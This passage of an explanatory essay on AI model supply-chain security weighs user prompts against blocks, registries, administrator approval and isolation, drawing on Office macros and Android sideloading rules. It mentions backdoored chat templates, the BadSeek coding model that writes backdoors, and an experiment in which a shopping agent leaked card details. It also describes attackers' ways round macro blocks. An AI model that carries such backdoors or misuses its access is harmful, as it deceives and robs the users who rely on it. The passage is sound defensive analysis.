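The same arrangement would be dangerous on a model hub. Chrome users trust one large company with a reputation to lose and a team to repair mistakes, but Mir2k's repositories were four days old when the attacker changed the templates.

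Silent updates also cause problems for developers who build websites on Gemini Nano, because a new version may answer differently from the one they tested. Their code can't read the model's version, so their sites can't block versions they haven't tested, and they may learn of a change only when visitors complain.

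## Blocks and administrator approval in place of a user prompt

Instead of asking the user, software can block an unverified component and make exceptions hard to get, or an organisation can have an administrator decide for everyone. Microsoft took the first approach with Office macros in 2022, and Google is now doing something similar with Android apps.

### Office macros after 2022

A macro is a small program stored in a document, often written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). Accountants use macros to automate spreadsheets. Criminals emailed documents containing hostile macros and persuaded recipients that they had to enable the macros to see the contents.

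Office already blocked macros until the user enabled them, but this took only one click on a button, according to Check Point Research's *The Death of "Please Enable Macros" and What It Means*. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove this button for files from the internet. Users now see a banner with the message that Microsoft has blocked the macros because the source is untrusted. Its Learn More button opens an article about the risk and how to enable the macros, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

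People who need a blocked macro can still run it. Microsoft's *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked* describes how to unblock a single file, every file in a chosen folder, or all macros from a publisher. The folder exception is the riskiest because it also covers any file saved there later.

Most of the macro attack counts come from Proofpoint, an email security company that groups related malicious emails into campaigns. The table uses Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* and Proofpoint figures reported by Dataconomy (2022) and Computer Weekly.

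| Type of campaign | October 2021 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with VBA macros | Just under 70 | Just over 21 |
| Emails with container files, such as ISO and RAR | About 70 | Close to 200 |
| Emails with Windows shortcut files | Not given | Up 1,675% |

Campaigns using macros fell by nearly 66% in 2022 and had almost disappeared by the spring of 2023, according to Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023). IBM's security research team, X-Force, found in 2023 that spam carrying documents with VBA macros had fallen 93% in a year.

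The block doesn't explain the whole decline. Microsoft had planned to start introducing it in April 2022, so some attackers switched methods before it reached most users. Microsoft had also announced a block on an older kind of Excel macro in October 2021. The figures also count attempted attacks, not infected computers. Still, criminals had relied on the one-click button for years and switched methods when Microsoft removed it, which suggests that the button had not been stopping many people.

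Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to downloaded files, and Office blocks macros in files that have it. Attackers turned to container files, such as ISO disc images, to get around this block. A downloaded ISO file gets the label but a spreadsheet inside it does not, so Office treats the spreadsheet as a local file and the user can enable its macros as before. Other containers held a shortcut that started the malware without any macro.

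Container campaigns grew by more than twice as much as VBA campaigns shrank, so the block didn't end malicious email, but it may have made attacks harder to carry out. Proofpoint reports that criminals who had used predictable methods for years now had to keep changing them. In Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Circumvent Microsoft Efforts to Block Macros* (2022), Rob Jenks of the security company Tanium said the substitutes show users more consent dialogs, which could make phishing less reliable.

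The same thing could happen with models. If a loader refused every component on which its gate fired, refusal would be 1, and the gate in the earlier invented example would stop 76% of harmful loads instead of 23%. Now let d be the share of attackers who respond by switching to a route that the gate doesn't cover. Then

share of harmful loads stopped = coverage × (1 − d) × enforcement

The block does no better than the prompt once d reaches 0.7, and about two-thirds of macro campaigns disappeared within nine months. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes the new route works every time. But attackers on model hubs already have good alternatives. The fake Privacy Filter told people to run a script, and the Mir2k models used a chat template. A block on custom code and pickle files would leave both of these routes open.

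### Android's one-day wait

Android has long allowed sideloading, which means installing apps from outside its official store. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity and register their apps before people could install them normally on certified Android devices. A full account costs $25 and requires a government ID, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*.

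The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven participating stores. They don't yet apply to apps sideloaded directly. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that Google will extend them to every country from January 2027, then over several months to every source of apps.

People can still install unregistered apps after completing what Google calls the advanced flow. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, describes its steps:

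1. The user turns on developer mode in the phone's settings.
2. The user confirms that nobody is coaching them to switch off the protection.
3. The user restarts the phone and signs in again, which cuts off any phone call or remote connection.
4. The user waits a day, then confirms the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
5. The user accepts the risks and allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

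After that, each unregistered app still triggers a warning, but the user can tap "Install Anyway". If the user turns the flow off, unregistered apps can no longer update normally. Developers can skip the wait by using ADB, a tool that installs apps from a connected computer.

Forsythe, who manages Android app safety at Google, says the wait is meant to disrupt scams in which a caller frightens someone into installing malware and stays on the line to talk them past the warnings. A day's delay gives the victim time to hang up and ask someone. It would help less when people want the app themselves, since someone who wants a fake game will probably still want it a day later.

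The advanced flow also grants broad approval. Someone who chooses "indefinitely" waits once and can then install any unregistered app with one tap. Android Authority (2026) reports that users can carry the choice over to a new phone. Choosing "indefinitely" resembles writing trust_remote_code=True into a program that loads whatever model its user names, although Android keeps showing a warning.

Android has a big advantage over model hubs, though. Google says registered apps make up more than 99% of installs, so few people will see the warning. As the earlier calculation for signed models showed, a warning this rare can be worth reading, as long as criminals don't register.

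Keep Android Open, a campaign against the registration rules, argues that developers of harmful apps can register too, and that a government ID doesn't make code safer. Google answers that registration makes it harder for a developer to return with a new harmful app after the old one is removed. Both claims can be true, since an identity check doesn't show what an app does but can make repeated attacks harder. The rules have applied for only about two months, in four countries, so it is too early to know how much harder.

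Critics object mainly that Google's advanced flow restricts users' freedom. The Keep Android Open campaign counts nine steps and a 24-hour wait to install software on a device the user owns. It adds that the flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change without updating the operating system. The campaign's claim that there is "no opt-out" is wrong now that Google has released the flow, but Google could still tighten or withdraw it.

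The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries that governments might also use the gate. It cites Apple's removal of ICEBlock, an app connected with US immigration enforcement, at least partly in response to threats from the US government, and Google's similar action soon afterwards. EFF also fears that governments will seek access to a database of nearly every Android developer, which could endanger someone who makes a privacy tool for dissidents. According to Biometric Update's *Fight over developer ID verification reshapes Android debate*, civil rights and open-source groups made a similar case in an open letter and warned that Google could disable any app for any reason.

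Keverenge (2026) reports in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that 82% of respondents to an Android Authority poll called the approach overkill or said it makes Android less open. The site's readers are Android enthusiasts, who are probably much more likely to sideload than other phone owners, so the poll doesn't show what most people think.

Google has made some concessions to students and hobbyists. They can get a free account without showing ID, and in November Google raised the number of devices they can share apps with from 20 to 50. That should be enough for a school project, but an anonymous developer with thousands of users would still need each of them to complete the advanced flow.

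A model hub or a maker of loading software would face the same objections if it decided which signers everyone could use. Those objections are much weaker inside a company, which owns the computers and is responsible for what happens on them.

### Enforcing a rule on models inside an organisation

An organisation that wants to enforce a rule on models needs a registry, which is an internal store of approved models, and a list of expected signers, which gives the identity that should have signed each publisher's models. It also needs a deployment check, which verifies a model before an application can load it and stops the application if verification fails. Google has such a check for software on its own servers, Binary Authorization for Borg, which Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* covers as part of its approach to AI.

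Here is an invented example. An insurance company wants to use "reader", the model from the fictional Northfield Lab, to summarise claims.

1. An employee requests the model by its repository name and the 40-character identifier of one version.
2. A quarantine machine, separate from the company's other systems, downloads that version without opening any of the files.
3. Software on this machine checks the lab's signature. The company's list gives release@northfield.example as the expected signer and names the login service that must confirm it. An administrator took both from the lab's own website. A valid signature from anybody else fails.
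4. The software accepts weights in safetensors and rejects pickle files. It scans everything and lists any custom code. A reviewer then reads the code and the chat template.
5. Testers disconnect the machine from the internet, run the model and check its answers to questions about old claims.
6. An administrator approves the model. The company's software makes a manifest of every file, signs it with the company's own key, and puts the files and the signed manifest in the registry.
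7. The claims team enters that exact version in its application's settings.
8. Each time a server starts the application, the deployment check verifies the company's signature and compares the files with the manifest. If everything matches, the application loads the model. Otherwise it doesn't start, and the security team gets an alert.

Nobody sees a yes/no question in step 8, so a tired employee can't carelessly approve the model. The check also runs before any loading library opens the files. If it blocks hostile files, an attacker can't use them to exploit a flaw like the ones in Diffusers and Transformers.

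The company relies on its own signature after step 6, so the process can handle models whose publishers never signed them. For example, the company can inspect a volunteer's GGUF file, sign it, and reject any copy that differs.

The same example shows what the check can and can't catch:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| An attacker changes the lab's repository after the approval | No effect, because the servers load the company's copy |
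| Somebody alters the chat template on a server | The file doesn't match the manifest, and the application doesn't start |
| An employee requests the model from a lookalike account, nfield-models | The signer is wrong, and the request fails at step 3 |
| An attacker used the lab's signing identity before the request | The signature passes, so only the review and tests can catch the attack |
| A developer downloads the model directly to a laptop | The deployment check never runs |

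Developers' laptops are probably the weakest point. A company can block model hubs on its network so that the registry is the only source of models, but this works only if the registry is quick to use. Some developers already work around trust_remote_code, and a registry that takes three weeks to approve a model would give them a stronger reason to bypass the rules.

Home users have nobody to run a registry for them, so only the makers of programs such as Ollama and LM Studio could set a similar rule. That again raises the critics' question of who controls the list.

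### Administrators and exceptions

Few models on public hubs are signed, so a strict rule requiring signatures would reject most of them. Employees will therefore ask for exceptions, and an administrator will have to decide whether to grant them.

One decision for everybody leaves fewer chances for a mistake. If five developers each decide independently whether to load the same hostile model, one approval is enough to let an attacker into the company.

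| How often each person refuses a hostile model | Chance that at least one of five developers approves | Chance that one administrator approves |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.8% | 70% |
| 90% | 41% | 10% |

Even an administrator who judges no better than the developers lowers the company's risk, because the attacker gets one chance to fool someone instead of five. An administrator can also spend an hour on a decision that would not be worth an hour of each developer's time, and the deployment check then applies that decision everywhere.

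The disadvantage is that an administrator's mistake affects everyone. If the administrator refuses hostile models 90% of the time, a hostile model that 500 people would use has a 10% chance of reaching all of them. With individual prompts and the same refusal rate, about 50 people would approve it every time. The average number of people exposed is the same, but the administrator's mistake would be much harder to clean up. People may also check an approved model less carefully, so they might be slower to report odd behaviour.

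An administrator with a long queue can start approving requests without proper review, just as users do with prompts. Suppose employees send 200 requests a week and a proper review takes 30 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours, so an administrator with 20 hours would have six minutes for each. Approving is the quickest way to clear the queue, and refusing brings complaints. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, the administrator will see one about every five weeks. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had answered at least 50 prompts refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands, and nothing about an administrator's job prevents the same decline.

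A company can keep the approval queue short by automatically accepting signatures from expected signers and reusing a decision when someone else requests the same files. It still has to review the contents of each new version, at least the templates and code, because a model signed with a stolen identity would pass the signature check.

The scope of an exception matters as much as the number of requests. Microsoft's trusted folders cover files that nobody has seen yet, and an Android user can allow unregistered apps forever. An exception for a model can instead cover one exact version for one application until a fixed date. But short expiry dates add to the approval queue, because each renewal is another request.

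The company can also test its reviewers by occasionally adding a harmless imitation of a hostile model to the queue, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. If the administrator approves it, the company learns before an attacker does that reviews have become a formality.

### Limiting the damage of a wrong yes

Isolation means running a component in an environment that limits what it can reach. The environment might be a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, or a container, which separates a program from the rest of the system but uses the same operating system core. The limits on that environment protect the user. A model that summarises documents usually does not need access to the internet, the user's passwords or most of the files on the disk.

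In 2024, JFrog reported a hostile pickle file that opened a connection from the victim's machine to an outside server. If the user approves the file in an environment with no network access and no stored passwords, the code still runs, but it can't connect to the server or find any passwords. Deleting the environment also deletes the code.

Isolation can also reduce the number of prompts. For example, OpenAI's coding agent can run most actions in a restricted environment without asking for approval. The model hubs don't isolate custom code during loading, so users have to set up isolation themselves.

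It does little against a model that behaves badly while staying within its limits:

- A backdoored template can still make the model give wrong answers, because it only changes the model's input.
- A coding model such as BadSeek can still write a backdoor into a web page, and the developer then takes the page out of the isolated environment and publishes it.
- An agent can misuse the access that its job requires. The shopping agent in Fogel and colleagues' experiment could not have bought anything without the card details and internet connection that it used to leak them.
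- A user can carry the attack out by hand, as with the Mir2k models, because the terminal would normally be outside any environment set up for the model.

The environment can also have flaws, or somebody can give it too much access for convenience. For example, a container that can read the developer's whole home folder protects very little.

Isolation is still worth having, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose half of the harm from hostile models comes from code that attacks the machine and half from the model's bad behaviour. If isolation prevents 90% of the first half and none of the second, it prevents 45% of the total, even if people approve every model. That is about twice the 23% in the consent gate example. Both figures are invented, and isolation would prevent less harm from agents, which need more access. But it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a hostile model, and it still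 works after a user has seen 50 prompts.

### What governments advise

Cyber security agencies from eight countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, have published joint guidance on AI supply chains. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) released it in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. The guidance is for large organisations, infrastructure operators and governments.

The agencies rely on checks by the organisation and don't suggest asking users to confirm a download. They advise organisations to keep a registry of verified, tested and approved model versions, and to test each new version before using it. They also recommend checking hashes and signatures, but acknowledge that these checks can't detect changes made before publication.

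Much of this matches the insurance company's process, but the agencies don't require enforcement. Their advice is voluntary, and each organisation decides which measures to prioritise. A company could follow the registry advice by keeping a spreadsheet of approved models while its servers still loaded any model. The agencies are firmer about drivers and firmware, the low-level software that runs hardware. They advise enforcing signatures and turning on verified boot, which checks a computer's software as it starts. The same advice would make sense for models.

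The agencies also advise organisations to check models when retrieving them. CoSAI recommends verifying a model just before loading it, which is stronger because a file can change on a company's own servers.

The agencies recommend formats that can't run code and settings such as weights_only, and they expect these to have few significant downsides. That is true for safetensors but looks optimistic for weights_only, which rejects some popular models. An organisation needs a plan for those models, or its staff will turn the setting off.

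According to its summary of changes, the March revision of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) added advice on quarantining outside data and testing whether models perform as expected. Performance tests can find a damaged model, but they would probably miss a template with a backdoor triggered by a chosen phrase. Reading the template, or replacing it with one the organisation wrote, would be a better defence.

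### Why keep an override

Even if blocks work better than prompts, refusing to load any unverified model, with no override, would shut out nearly everything on the public hubs because so few models are signed. Almost all of those models are harmless.

Researchers and small developers would lose most. A doctoral student who invents a new architecture has to share custom code, and may never have set up a signing identity. Volunteers who compress models for home computers can't pass on the original developer's signature. Security researchers need to load hostile models, since otherwise nobody could have studied the Mir2k templates. Some publishers have good reasons to remain anonymous, and a signature tied to an email account could expose them, a risk EFF also fears for Android developers.

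A block without an override would also give great power to whoever maintains the list of signers. A hub could remove a competitor's models or give in to government pressure, and users would have no way to override its decision.

The argument against an override is that attackers will ask people to use it. For years, macro attacks used documents that told the reader to click the button that enabled macros. The uploader of a hostile model could put instructions for the override on its description page, with a plausible reason to follow them. Google's day-long wait is a reasonable defense against a scammer on the phone, but it would do less against a page that someone reads alone. A researcher who tries several new models a week would also quickly choose to allow them all indefinitely.

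For models, it seems better to restrict what the override permits than to make people wait for it. An override could apply to one exact version and load the model in an isolated environment, without access to the network or the user's files. The student's colleagues could then try the new architecture the same day, and a hostile model would have little to steal. People would decide separately whether to give a model more access, and only for the few models they kept using. Another option, based on Android's 50-device accounts, is to let a small publisher's unsigned model load normally for a limited group of people the publisher has named.

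Companies should be able to turn the override off on their own machines and send employees to an administrator instead. Google's Android rules already treat company-managed devices differently. Apps that a company distributes to these devices through its own store need no registration, because an administrator has vetted them.
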